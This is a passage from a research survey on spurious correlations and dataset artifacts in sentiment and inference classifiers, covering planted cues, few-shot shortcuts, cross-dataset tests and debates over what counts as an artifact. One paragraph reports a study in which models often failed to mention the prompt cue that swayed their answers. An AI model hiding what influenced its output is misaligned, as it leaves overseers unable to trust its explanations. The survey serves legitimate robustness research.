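Another approach is to tell the model about the cue during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews. Every review that mentioned ambiance had one of the two highest sentiment scores, and every other review had one of the three lowest. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, which made the pattern easier to learn. Accuracy fell when they reversed the pattern in the test reviews. They then repeated the training with an added instruction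 to give reviews that mention ambiance a higher score, and left the instruction out at test time. The best version of the instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The idea is that a model told to use the cue is less likely to learn it as a habit. An instruction that named the wrong topic, such as food, worked much less well, so the method requires knowing the artifact beforehand. It would be easy to try on known artifacts in IMDb, such as ratings. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a similar link between ambiance and positive reviews, and removes every counter-example from the training data.

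### Cues in the examples of a prompt

A language model can also pick up a planted cue without any training, from the labelled examples in a few-shot prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) used prompts with four examples each. They added a cue to the examples with one label, and then to test texts with a different label. The cue was either the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut."

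The table shows results for OPT, a family of language models, on SST2 and a set of product reviews. The first results column shows accuracy without the cue, and the other columns show the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | SST2, no cue | SST2, "movie" | SST2, sentence | Products, "movie" | Products, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 7.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 3.8 | 58.6 |
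| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 34.6 |

The added words alone don't explain the drops, because accuracy changed far less when the cue was only in the examples or only in the test texts. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such cues. Three of the four columns fit that conclusion, but on product reviews with the planted sentence, the largest model had the smallest drop.

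One example was enough to teach the pattern. In prompts with eight examples, a cue in a single example caused a larger drop than a cue in four. Coverage and purity mean little in such a short prompt, since one example with the cue already gives a purity of 100%. Someone who picks a few IMDb reviews as examples could therefore create an artifact by accident, for instance if the only review that mentions a sequel is negative.

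More recent work on prompts has moved from sentiment to other tasks. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tests whether models still answer according to the facts when given examples that imply a false rule. Among Qwen3 models without assistant training, larger ones were better at learning from examples but worse at resisting misleading ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much newer model than OPT, scored only 13.56%.

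Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the attention heads behind such effects in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used cues more obvious than a stray word. In one, the prompt showed the same multiple-choice question earlier with a wrong answer, and in another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Where a cue had changed a correct answer, they reset eight heads to the values they had without the cue. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers, while resetting random heads restored at most 8%.

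As in ActorCorr, a few heads account for much of the cue's effect. But GPT-2 had to learn from training reviews that a name went with a label, whereas the heads that Gupta and colleagues found were already present after pretraining and could act on a cue that appeared only in the prompt. The effect was spread over more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, however, and the heads they found had only a modest effect outside multiple-choice questions.

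Training a model to ignore one kind of cue doesn't teach it when a cue is useful. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models to give the same answer whether or not the prompt suggested one. This reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. The training had a weaker effect on other kinds of cue, including wrongly labelled examples, and resetting the heads still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors. A classifier trained to ignore ratings in reviews could also lose useful information, since most of those ratings are correct.

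A planted cue might be easier to notice if the model mentioned it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested whether models do this, using seven kinds of cue, including misleading examples. Models trained to reason step by step were much more reliable than models such as GPT-4o at describing the cue that had influenced them. The test used general-knowledge questions, in which a cue is easier to put into words than a slight association between a name and a label.

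### From planted names to real ones

ActorCorr shows that GPT-2 can learn to rely on a name from a few dozen reviews, but its 33-point drop is a poor estimate of the effect of real names in IMDb, because the planted names always appeared with one label. The groups of names that Friedman and colleagues found in IMDb sometimes appear with the opposite label, and individual names may be less consistent than the groups.

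Real names are also rarer. The group that includes Ed Wood and Uwe Boll has at least five names but only 174 training reviews, so each name averages roughly 35 reviews, or 0.14% of the training set. That is close to the 0.1% level in ActorCorr, where the good name lowered performance on negative reviews by 0 to 16 points.

The excerpts probably exaggerate the effect further. Each has only two sentences, usually chosen because they contain a name. They gave GPT-2 so little evidence of sentiment that it classified only 77% of them correctly with the original names. A full review would contain more praise or complaint to outweigh the name. Planting the same names in full reviews would show how much this matters, but Eshuijs and colleagues didn't test that.

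Pretraining may make real names easier to learn as cues. A model that has read millions of web pages may already associate Uwe Boll with bad films, and might need fewer reviews to learn the pattern. The names in ActorCorr were also real, and although the researchers say they chose them arbitrarily, the good ones belong to widely praised actors. Reputation alone seems to have had little effect, since the good name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by less than a point on average when only two or three training reviews contained a planted name. Reversing the roles, with Adam Sandler as the good name and Morgan Freeman as the bad one, would test whether reputation speeds up learning.

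Some evidence also comes from cues that nobody planted. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose patterns in IMDb and kept the ten that scored best on a mix of coverage and association with the label. All ten were groups of sentiment words, such as "superb" and "excellent". Eight were common enough to test on BERT. Editing out the words while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's probability for the label usually associated with them by only 0.7 percentage points on average, and none of the eight changes was statistically significant.

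This suggests that BERT doesn't depend on particular sentiment words when the rest of the review expresses the same opinion. It doesn't show whether BERT uses names or ratings, since neither was among the ten patterns. A search that rewards coverage would probably miss a name that appears in one review in 700, even though ActorCorr suggests that this can be enough for a model to learn it.

GPT-2 was released in 2019 and is very small by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the ActorCorr experiment with a newer model. The mixed results for Llama and OPT give little basis for predicting whether a larger model would rely on the names more or less.

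## Tests on misleading reviews and on other datasets

Planting or editing a cue lets researchers control a classifier's input, but the resulting reviews are not exactly what people wrote. Two other designs leave the texts unchanged. One scores a classifier only on counter-examples, such as favourable reviews that contain a low rating. The other scores it on texts from another source, where the cue is missing or goes with the opposite label. For example, "4/5" in a Yelp review is a good rating, whereas a "4" in an IMDb review is often part of a bad one.

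Both designs measure errors on real texts. The difficulty lies in working out what caused the errors.

### Scoring only the counter-examples

Friedman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on two sentence-pair datasets, SNLI and QQP. QQP contains pairs of Quora questions, labelled by whether they have the same meaning. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each model labelled correctly for six of the 18 patterns tested. "Supporting" pairs have the pattern's usual label, and "counter" pairs have a different one.

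| Pattern | BERT, supporting | BERT, counter | RoBERTa, supporting | RoBERTa, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI: subject changes to its opposite | 96.9 | 61.5 | 97.3 | 76.9 |
| SNLI: verb changes to its opposite | 99.4 | 55.6 | 98.8 | 66.7 |
| SNLI: second sentence adds an adjective | 94.4 | 69.2 | 94.2 | 74.1 |
| QQP: both questions name a popular topic | 98.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 | 66.7 |
| QQP: both are how-to questions | 90.3 | 71.2 | 92.3 | 73.0 |
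| QQP: second question omits a word | 85.4 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.9 |

BERT did worse on the counter-examples for 17 of the 18 patterns, all except the omitted word. Some of these accuracies are imprecise because few held-out pairs contradict the pattern. Judging by the counts in the training data, there are only about 27 such pairs for opposite subjects and about 13 for opposite verbs.

Friedman and colleagues did not measure accuracy on counter-examples for IMDb or SUBJ, and nobody appears to have since tested ratings, names or phrases such as "his wife" in this way. Complete ratings would be hard to test because only 18 IMDb training reviews are counter-examples. If the test set has a similar number, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Other cues have enough counter-examples, with about 85 for the "positive" names and more than 300 each for lengths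 of time and for the "his wife" group in SUBJ.

Even with enough texts, a classifier that uses no shortcut can be more accurate on supporting examples than on counter-examples. The two groups have different labels, and the classifier may be better at recognising one of them. Suppose it recognises 95% of negative reviews and 85% of positive ones, and ignores names. For a name that usually appears in negative reviews, its accuracy will be about 95% on the supporting examples and 85% on the counter-examples. It is fairer to compare its accuracy on the counter-examples with its accuracy on texts that have the same label but lack the cue.

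Counter-examples may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the cue. A favourable review that contains "worst" or "terrible" is probably more mixed than most, so a careful reader might hesitate over it too. Ravuru and Srivastava saw something similar on IMDb. According to their appendix, all eight groups of sentiment words they tested on BERT had passed their screening on counter-examples, yet editing the words out had hardly any effect.

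Some counter-examples in SUBJ are probably mislabelled, such as critics' snippets that only retell the plot. Anyone running the test there would first have to read the sentences and remove the mislabelled ones.

### "Spielberg" and other misleading words

Wang and Culotta (2020) tested many words at once in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. Their example is "Spielberg", a name that is correlated with positive reviews but expresses no praise. They call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label, and spurious otherwise.

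Wang and Culotta used two sentiment datasets. The one they call "IMDB" contains 10,662 sentences from film reviews that Pang and Lee released in 2005. It is now usually known as the Rotten Tomatoes dataset and is different from the IMDb collection of 50,000 reviews. The other has 20,232 sentences from reviews in Amazon's Kindle Store, each labelled by the star rating of the whole review. Wang and Culotta checked 500 of the Kindle sentences by hand and found that the label fitted 484.

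The words studied were those with the largest weights in a linear bag-of-words classifier, including 366 from the film data. Two people judged words as spurious or genuine and agreed on 96% of them. They judged 90 of the film words spurious and 174 genuine. One of the spurious words, "Seagal", had a larger weight than "failure".

Wang and Culotta then trained a second program to make this judgement for new words. It looks for pairs of similar contexts:

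1. Take a sentence that contains the word, and keep up to five words on either side of it.
2. Represent this context with BERT, leaving out the word itself.
3. Find the most similar context around a different word in another sentence.
4. Subtract the second sentence's label from the first's, counting positive as 1 and negative as −1.
5. Average the result over all sentences that contain the word.

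For instance, the program matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with "it's rare to see a movie that". The first sentence is positive and the second negative, so the difference is 2, which is evidence that "refreshing" matters. It also matched a sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" to one with "under the direction of kevin". Both are positive, so the difference is 0.

Good matches don't always exist, so the program also measures how similar the contexts are. It was moderately successful. Given a randomly chosen spurious word and a randomly chosen genuine one, it ranked the spurious word as more suspect 78% of the time in the film data and 66% in the Kindle data. This measure is called AUC, and guessing would give 50%. A version trained only on Kindle words still reached 74% on the film words, and correctly classified "Spielberg" as spurious.

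Wang and Culotta tested the sentiment classifier last. They split test sentences into a "minority group", where a spurious word suggests the wrong label, and a "majority group", where it suggests the right one. A negative sentence containing "Spielberg", for example, belongs to the minority group. They then removed words from the classifier's vocabulary, starting with the most suspect, and measured how well it separated positive from negative sentences in each group.

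Removing the words raised AUC in the minority group by up to 20% for film sentences and up to 30% for Kindle sentences. Wang and Culotta give these gains as numbers but show the scores before and after removal only as curves. In the majority group, AUC fell by about 20% on both datasets. Because the majority group was larger, overall AUC gradually declined.

This trade-off is to be expected. Suppose a name has a purity of 90%, and removing it raises accuracy by 20 points on its counter-examples and lowers it by 20 points on its supporting examples. Accuracy on all texts with the name then falls by 16 points. Removal would raise overall accuracy only where the name had come to predict the opposite label, for example after a popular director made several bad films. Researchers who relied on an ordinary benchmark score would therefore have reason to keep such words, even if the classifier misjudged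 nearly every counter-example.

These results are for a linear classifier applied to single sentences, a combination that favours shortcuts. The classifier gives "Spielberg" the same weight in every sentence, and a single sentence has few other words to outweigh it.

### Finding the words by comparing datasets

That method required people to label words. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tried to find shortcut words automatically. They assumed that words such as "terrible" matter in every kind of review, whereas a shortcut helps only in the dataset it came from. They fine-tuned BERT and filtered its vocabulary in three steps.

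They began with attention scores, which measure how much weight BERT gives each word when it builds its summary of the text. They averaged each word's scores over a dataset, taking the predicted label into account, and lowered the rank of rare words. They then ran the same model on a second dataset and kept the words that were much more important in the first. For the film passages in SST-2, the second dataset was Yelp.

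This comparison still picks out words such as "delicious", which expresses an opinion but rarely appears in film reviews. So in the final step they replaced each remaining word with synonyms or related terms. If accuracy hardly changed, they assumed the word was genuine and dropped it from the list. In one product review, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" turned a positive prediction negative. Some replacements make odd sentences, however. In another review, "keep bread I made fresh" became "keep loaf I made fresh", and the changed prediction may partly reflect the strange wording.

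Three paid annotators judged whether each word on the lists determined the sentiment of sample sentences. Among the top 50 words for SST-2, 2% were shortcuts after the attention step, 4% after the comparison with Yelp, and 32% after the synonym step. After the synonym step, the figure was 56% for Yelp and 100% for reviews of kitchen products, where the list was full of brand names such as Cuisinart and Pyrex. The shortcuts in SST-2 included "recycled", "sitcom" and "longest". Like "Spielberg", most of these words are obviously related to the subject of the reviews.

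Wang and colleagues tested whether the shortcuts did harm by masking the confirmed ones in the training texts, retraining BERT, and testing it on other datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | No masking | Shortcuts masked in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | kitchen products | 87.43 | 87.72 |
| SST-2 | electronics | 84.30 | 84.13 |
| Kitchen products | SST-2 | 71.45 | 72.82 |
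| Kitchen products | electronics | 98.22 | 98.60 |
| Electronics | SST-2 | 73.05 | 74.08 |
| Electronics | kitchen products | 98.79 | 98.79 |

The largest gain was 1.4 points, and one score fell slightly. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. A model trained on kitchen reviews scored about 27 points lower on film passages than on electronics, and masking narrowed that gap by only about one point. Either the masked words had little to do with the gap, or many other shortcuts remained.

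Wang and colleagues also tested the kitchen model on reviews that contained a shortcut. Accuracy was 99.15% both before and after masking in training. The retrained model corrected some of the original errors, but since accuracy didn't change, it must have made about as many new ones.

Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the comparison between datasets can find a shortcut only if the second dataset lacks it. Comparing IMDb with Yelp could identify film directors as a shortcut in IMDb, but it could not identify a habit that reviewers on both sites share.

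### Classifiers that read only stop words

Stop words are very common words, such as "the", "of" and "it", that researchers often delete because they carry little meaning. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) instead deleted everything except the stop words, shuffled them, and fine-tuned BERT on the result.

They used five sentiment datasets and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. One sentiment dataset consists of tweets labelled with six emotions, which they merged into positive and negative. Each test set had equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They also computed a simple score without a neural network by adding up a log-count ratio for each stop word in a text, much as naive Bayes does. The table shows accuracy in percent.

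| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, stop words only | Simple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.2 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.2 | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| SST | 92.4 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
| Yelp | 97.6 | 77.3 | 70.4 |
| Twitter emotions | 98.4 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| BoolQ | 66.9 | 63.1 | 57.5 |

BERT labelled more than two thirds of IMDb reviews correctly from stop words that look like a meaningless jumble to a human reader. Liusie and colleagues attribute this entirely to spurious features, but their stop word list, taken from the standard software library NLTK, includes "not", "no", "too" and "very". Some of these words have some connection to sentiment, since a review that uses "not" and "too" often is more likely to be a complaint. The number of stop words also indicates roughly how long the review was. Repeating the test without the negations and intensifiers would show how much accuracy remains.

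The tests didn't include SUBJ. A classifier would probably do well on it using stop words alone, since "his", "he" and "when" suit plot summaries and "you" and "if" suit criticism.

Liusie and colleagues next tested whether models trained on complete IMDb reviews had learned these patterns, and whether the patterns misled the models elsewhere. They compared BERT with a network of the same design that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. They tested both on full texts and on shuffled stop words.

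| Tested on | BERT, full text | BERT, stop words | No pretraining, full text | No pretraining, stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.2 | 57.7 | 88.2 | 60.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 82.1 | 53.7 | 73.7 | 57.3 |
| Twitter emotions | 71.2 | 50.0 | 59.1 | 50.5 |

Both models had learned something about stop words from IMDb that helped a little on Rotten Tomatoes, which also contains film reviews, but not on tweets.

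To test whether relying on stop words hurt the models' predictions, they sorted the tweets by the simple score calculated from IMDb. This score was almost unrelated to the tweets' true labels, but the network without pretraining was still more likely to predict "positive" when a tweet's stop words resembled those of positive IMDb reviews. BERT showed this tendency only mildly. Models trained on Yelp and tested on SST-2 behaved similarly.

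This is direct evidence that a pattern from IMDb can affect predictions where it no longer holds. But Liusie and colleagues didn't measure how many errors it caused, and for BERT the number is probably small. BERT's accuracy fell by 23 points between IMDb and the tweets, so most of that drop probably has another cause.

### From IMDb to other data

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report the most recent figures for an IMDb-trained classifier, although they still use BERT. They trained the model once, so small differences may be due to chance. The table compares their results with those of Liusie and colleagues.

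| Tested on | Liusie and colleagues, 2022 | Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.2 | 92.1 |
| Yelp | | 91.4 |
| SST-2 | | 87.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 82.1 | |
| Tweets | 71.2 | 79.0 |

BERT's accuracy was less than a point lower on Yelp, whose reviews aren't about films, than on IMDb. It fell further on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, which are about films. This suggests that BERT doesn't depend heavily on film vocabulary, and that length and style matter more than subject. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes consist of short passages, averaging 19 tokens in SST-2 against 231 in IMDb, while Yelp has full reviews by ordinary customers.

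A drop in accuracy also depends on how hard the new texts are for any classifier. When Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, it scored 85.2% on that dataset. The IMDb-trained model scored 3.1 points lower, so about nine of the 12 points it lost relative to IMDb might reflect harder texts. This comparison is rough because Rotten Tomatoes has less than half as many training texts as IMDb. Harder texts don't explain the drop on the tweets, because a model trained on tweets scored 98.4%, 27 points higher than the IMDb-trained model.

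The same comparison makes the Yelp result look less impressive. BERT trained on Yelp reached 97.6%, about six points more than the IMDb-trained model. Differences in how the two papers prepared Yelp may explain some of that gap, as may the Yelp-trained model's 448,000 training reviews. Still, a small drop in accuracy can hide a real mismatch between two datasets if the new one is easier.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried to improve transfer by making BERT less dependent on the eight groups of sentiment words. In one method, they chose training reviews so that each group of words appeared equally often with both labels, then retrained only BERT's last layer. Accuracy rose by about one point on SST-2 but fell by about one on Yelp and almost four on the tweets. The drops make sense if the words are real evidence of sentiment. Nobody appears to have deleted ratings or names from the IMDb training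 reviews and then tested the model on other data.

### What else changes between datasets

Several differences between datasets can lower a classifier's accuracy even if it uses no shortcuts. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes some of them for three datasets that researchers often use together.

| | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
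|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | registered users | professional critics | customers |
| Subject | films | films | businesses |
| Typical length | long | short | varies |
| Positive label | at least 7 of 10 | set by the dataset | at least 4 of 5 stars |
| Negative label | at most 4 of 10 | set by the dataset | at most 2 of 5 stars |

New vocabulary is the most obvious reason a model does worse on other datasets, and it has nothing to do with artifacts. A model trained on film reviews may never have learned that "soggy" is a complaint about chips. Wang and Culotta give the example of "typo", which is a sign of a bad review for a Kindle book but is hardly relevant to a film.

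A long review may contain a dozen clues to the reviewer's opinion, so a classifier can miss half of them and still answer correctly, but missing one clue in a single sentence may lead to the wrong answer.

The datasets also use different cut-offs for labels. IMDb's positive class starts at 7 out of 10, equivalent to about three and a half stars, so it includes milder praise than Yelp's. These lukewarm reviews should lower accuracy when a model trained on Yelp is tested on IMDb. A model trained on IMDb should do better on Yelp because the test leaves them out, which may partly explain the good result there.

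The task is different for the tweets, because Liusie and colleagues counted surprise as positive and sadness as negative. A person can be sad about a wonderful film or surprised by an awful one, so a model that has correctly learned to judge praise and complaint will give some answers that are marked wrong.

The 2025 paper builds 100 test sets of 250 reviews, mixing two datasets in proportions that shift gradually from all source to all target. This design is useful for the paper's purpose of testing methods that predict a classifier's accuracy without labels, but it can't separate the causes, because length, subject and authorship all change together with the proportions. All three datasets have equal numbers of each label, which rules out a different mix of labels as an explanation.

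Researchers can separate the causes only by changing one thing at a time. They could cut IMDb reviews to the length of SST-2 passages, or apply Yelp's cut-offs to the scores in the IMDb file names. To test for a shortcut, they could compare errors on target texts with and without the cue. For names, they could collect new reviews of well-liked films by directors whose IMDb reviews are mostly negative. Those reviews would have the same subject and style as the training data, but the director's name would predict the wrong label.

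### SUBJ and sentences labelled by people

The equivalent test for SUBJ would be to train a model on its review snippets and plot summaries, then test it on sentences that people had judged to be subjective or objective. A model that had only learned to tell film criticism from plot summary should do poorly on sentences from news articles, which rarely contain phrases like "running time" or "falls in love".

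Nobody appears to have published this test, although suitable data exists. *A Corpus for Sentence-level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (2023) provides sentences labelled under written guidelines, and keeps all sentences from an article in the same part of the data. Its transfer experiments are between English and Italian news, so they do not test whether a model trained on film text can detect subjectivity in news.

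*SubjQA* (2020), a dataset of questions and answers about reviews, comes closer to a cross-dataset test because it uses SUBJ as well as its own subjectivity labels. On these data, a classifier that uses context did far better than TextBlob, which relies on a dictionary of sentiment words. But good scores on two datasets don't show that a model trained on one would work on the other.

*SubjQA* also repeats Pang and Lee's filtering experiment. Keeping only the most subjective sentences worked better than using all the sentences or the same number of objective ones, but neither this experiment nor the 2004 one tested the filter on news.

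## Arguments over which correlations count as artifacts

Whether a cue is an artifact depends on which correlations belong to the task. Tests on counter-examples and other datasets can't settle this, although they can show that a classifier makes mistakes when the cue is misleading. Few researchers would object if a sentiment classifier ignored the name "Uwe Boll", but researchers disagree about whether it should ignore the rating "4/10" or even the word "amazing".

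### The case against every single-word correlation

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues argue that in a task that requires full understanding of language, no single word should predict the label. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Understanding a text means combining many pieces of meaning, each of which reveals little about the whole.
2. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in negated, sarcastic or figurative passages, and doesn't judge a review by that word alone.
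3. If "amazing" predicts the label, a program can score well without combining anything.
4. A dataset that tests understanding should therefore make every word uninformative by itself.

They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. If the two labels are equally common, *p*(*y* | *w*) is then one half for every word *w*, so every word has a purity of 50%. Under this definition, any detectable departure from 50% is spurious, whatever the word means.

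Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful when the only goal is to sort film reviews accurately. But they call it a red herring in tests of whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

The step from 2 to 4 is open to challenge, because a reader who doesn't rely on "amazing" alone may still find it informative. Someone who knew only that a review contained the word would guess "positive" and usually be right. Gardner and colleagues would reply that this guess draws on knowledge of how often reviewers use the word in praise, not on what a particular review means. The main dispute is over whether that knowledge is part of understanding language.

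To explain where the correlations come from, they use the biased collector described earlier, who starts with a word split evenly between the labels and ends with a purity of 1/(2 − *r*). We can run this formula backwards to find the discard probability *r* that would produce an observed purity *p*, which is 2 − 1/*p*. For the low ratings in IMDb, with a purity of 96.8%, *r* is about 0.97. For lengths of time, with a purity of 76.7%, it is about 0.70. (Here the collector discards positive texts, since both cues go with negative reviews.)

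Favourable reviews containing "4/10" are rare because people who like a film seldom give it a 4, not because anyone discarded 97% of them. Gardner and colleagues present the model only as an approximation of the resulting data, rather than a realistic account of how people build datasets, and they include ordinary word frequencies among the biases it represents. The unbiased collection the model starts from is therefore an assumption about what the task should be, and may not match any reviews that people have written.

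Under this model, collecting data from more writers tends to cancel out their biases if those biases are unrelated. But nearly all reviewers use "amazing" mostly as praise, so adding reviewers won't remove that correlation. The statistical test also becomes more sensitive as a dataset grows, so the number of words it flags depends partly on the dataset's size. A random sample of about a quarter of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, had far fewer flagged words than the full set.

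Gardner and colleagues allow an exception in another task, deciding what a prepositional phrase modifies. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase modifies the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", it modifies the noun. When the verb is "have" and the preposition is "of", the phrase almost always modifies the noun. They say this strong correlation is not an artifact because the answer is nearly determined by English grammar. They needed knowledge of English to make that judgement, since a test based only on counts would have flagged the pair.

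### Eisenstein's pizza and sushi

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the test for a spurious correlation should be whether the label stays the same when someone changes the word. Informativeness can't be the test, on this view, because words will be informative about labels in almost any realistic collection. Kaushik and colleagues had adopted a similar causal test when they designed their rewritten reviews. Eisenstein adds a small artificial language in which informativeness and the causal test give different results.

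Every sentence in this language has a topic, a verb phrase and a description, as in "The pizza / was not / too greasy". A grammar first chooses the topic and the opinion together:

- pizza with a positive opinion, or sushi with a negative one: probability (1 + α)/4 each
- pizza with a negative opinion, or sushi with a positive one: probability (1 − α)/4 each

It then generates the wording. A positive opinion is expressed with a plain verb and a favourable description ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise with a negated verb and an unfavourable one ("was not disappointing"). A negative opinion is expressed with a plain verb and an unfavourable description with probability β₋, and otherwise with a negated verb and a favourable one ("was not delicious").

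In the causal model, the sentiment label depends on the verb phrase and the description in the finished sentence, not on the topic. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" therefore leaves the sentiment the same, while removing "not" reverses it.

The purities follow from the grammar:

*p*(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

*p*(negative | negated verb) = (1 − β₋) / (2 − β₊ − β₋)

*p*(positive | favourable description) = β₊ / (1 + β₊ − β₋)

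Suppose α is 0.6, β₊ is 0.95 and β₋ is 0.8, so most people like pizza and "not good" is more common than "not bad". The table compares these invented values with a fully balanced version, in which α is 0 and both β values are 0.5.

| Cue | Purity, unbalanced | Purity, balanced | Effect of changing the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 80% | 50% | none |
| "not" | 80% | 50% | reverses the sentiment |
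| "delicious" | 83% | 50% | reverses the sentiment |

In the unbalanced version, all three cues predict the label about equally well, but changing "pizza" does not change the label. In the balanced version, none of the cues predicts the label, yet changing "not" or "delicious" still reverses it. Whether a word predicts the label is therefore a separate question from whether changing the word would change the label.

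Full balance is also implausible, because people would have to express half of their praise as "not disappointing" and half of their complaints as "not delicious". A larger grammar would add more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects real datasets to meet them very rarely.

The argument for worrying more about "pizza" than "delicious" is that its correlation with sentiment is more likely to change. People in another city might prefer sushi, which would make α negative and cause errors in a classifier that had learned to associate "pizza" with positive sentiment. It is harder to imagine "delicious" becoming negative. Eisenstein therefore recommends concentrating on cues that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't affect it. He gives the example of film reviews, whose sentiment should not change with the actors' identities even though the two are statistically related.

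His test has limits too. Nobody has a complete causal model of real reviews, so researchers must use their knowledge of the subject to decide which changes should matter. The test also treats "not" and "delicious" alike, although much of the research on artifacts began with the discovery that "not" predicts contradictions in sentence pairs.

Eisenstein treats the text as the cause of the label, while acknowledging that a writer may have the label in mind first. In IMDb and SUBJ, however, editing the text would not change the recorded label, which comes from the reviewer's score in IMDb and from the website where the sentence appeared in SUBJ. The test makes sense for these datasets only if "the label" means what a careful reader would assign. For SUBJ, that reader would have to judge whether a sentence is an opinion, regardless of where it was published.

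### Specifying the ideal data

Pezeshkpour and colleagues define an artifact as a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but would not in ideal data for the task. Under this definition, "amazing" may not count as an artifact, since people would use it as praise in almost any sample of reviews. But applying the definition requires deciding what ideal data would look like, and different choices lead to different conclusions about which features are artifacts.

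As a practical substitute, Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining expert annotators who label texts drawn at random from wherever the classifier will be used. For IMDb, this would mean collecting new reviews from the site. Some reviewers would still type "8/10", and the experts would label most of those reviews positive, so the correlation would remain and the rating would not be an artifact. Yet Pezeshkpour and colleagues do count ratings as an artifact, so their ideal collection must exclude reviews with ratings, or at least the ratings themselves.

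Whether a name counts as an artifact also depends on the ideal data the benchmark is compared with. "Uwe Boll" will probably still predict complaints in next year's IMDb reviews, but the correlation would disappear in a collection where every director had made equally many good and bad films. Similarly, in SUBJ, "his wife" often signals plot description if the ideal is sentences from film reviews, but across all kinds of writing it should be a weak predictor of whether the writer is giving an opinion.

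Researchers seldom make this choice explicit. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed how papers justify calling a correlation spurious. Of the 287 papers covered in the version published in 2026, 44% judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data, 36% by whether it is relevant to the task, 28% by whether it is harmful, and 18% by whether a person would use it. Only 4% used a causal definition. (A paper could count in several groups.) Bell and Wang found that researchers who appealed to generalisation rarely specified which new data they meant. They need to specify this because no correlation holds in every possible dataset.

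*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, formally defines them as associations between a label and a "spurious attribute" that is non-predictive of the label. A researcher who already knows which attributes are non-predictive can apply this definition, but can't use it to decide whether "90 minutes" is one of them.

### Necessary and sufficient cues

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers use "spurious" for two kinds of cue that need different treatment. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing the name with another would not change the correct label. Removing "not" from a sentence may change it, so a good classifier has to consider both the word and what it negates, rather than rely on "not" alone.

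They describe the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- **Probability of necessity:** among texts that contain the cue and have a given label, how often the label would change if another fitting word replaced the cue.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** among texts that lack the cue and have a different label, how often inserting the cue would produce the given label.

"Spielberg" has a low probability of being either necessary or sufficient for the label, so it is irrelevant. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a cue as one minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. They admit that this definition may be too strict, because context can change the effect of almost any word, and so almost every word would be at least slightly spurious. In practice, they would treat a cue with high sufficiency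 as genuine.

Context can also make an otherwise irrelevant cue matter. Their example is a review that places a film "on a similar level as Titanic", where the title conveys the praise. In "Almost as good as Uwe Boll", the name would likewise convey an insult.

These probabilities are easier to apply to single sentences than to whole reviews. In a short sentence, replacing "amazing" with "dreadful" usually reverses the sentiment. In a review of 231 words, the IMDb average, the same replacement often leaves enough praise to keep the label the same, and adding one "amazing" to a long complaint won't make it favourable. Both probabilities could then be low, as they are for "Spielberg", even though "amazing" still expresses praise. One remedy is to treat all the praise in a review as a single feature.

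*Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) makes a simpler distinction between reasonable heuristics and spurious correlations, which have little or no basis in language and come from the particular sample. It counts associating "good" with positive reviews as a reasonable heuristic, though one that fails under negation or sarcasm. On this view, a classifier that relies on "good" is limited but has learned something about English.

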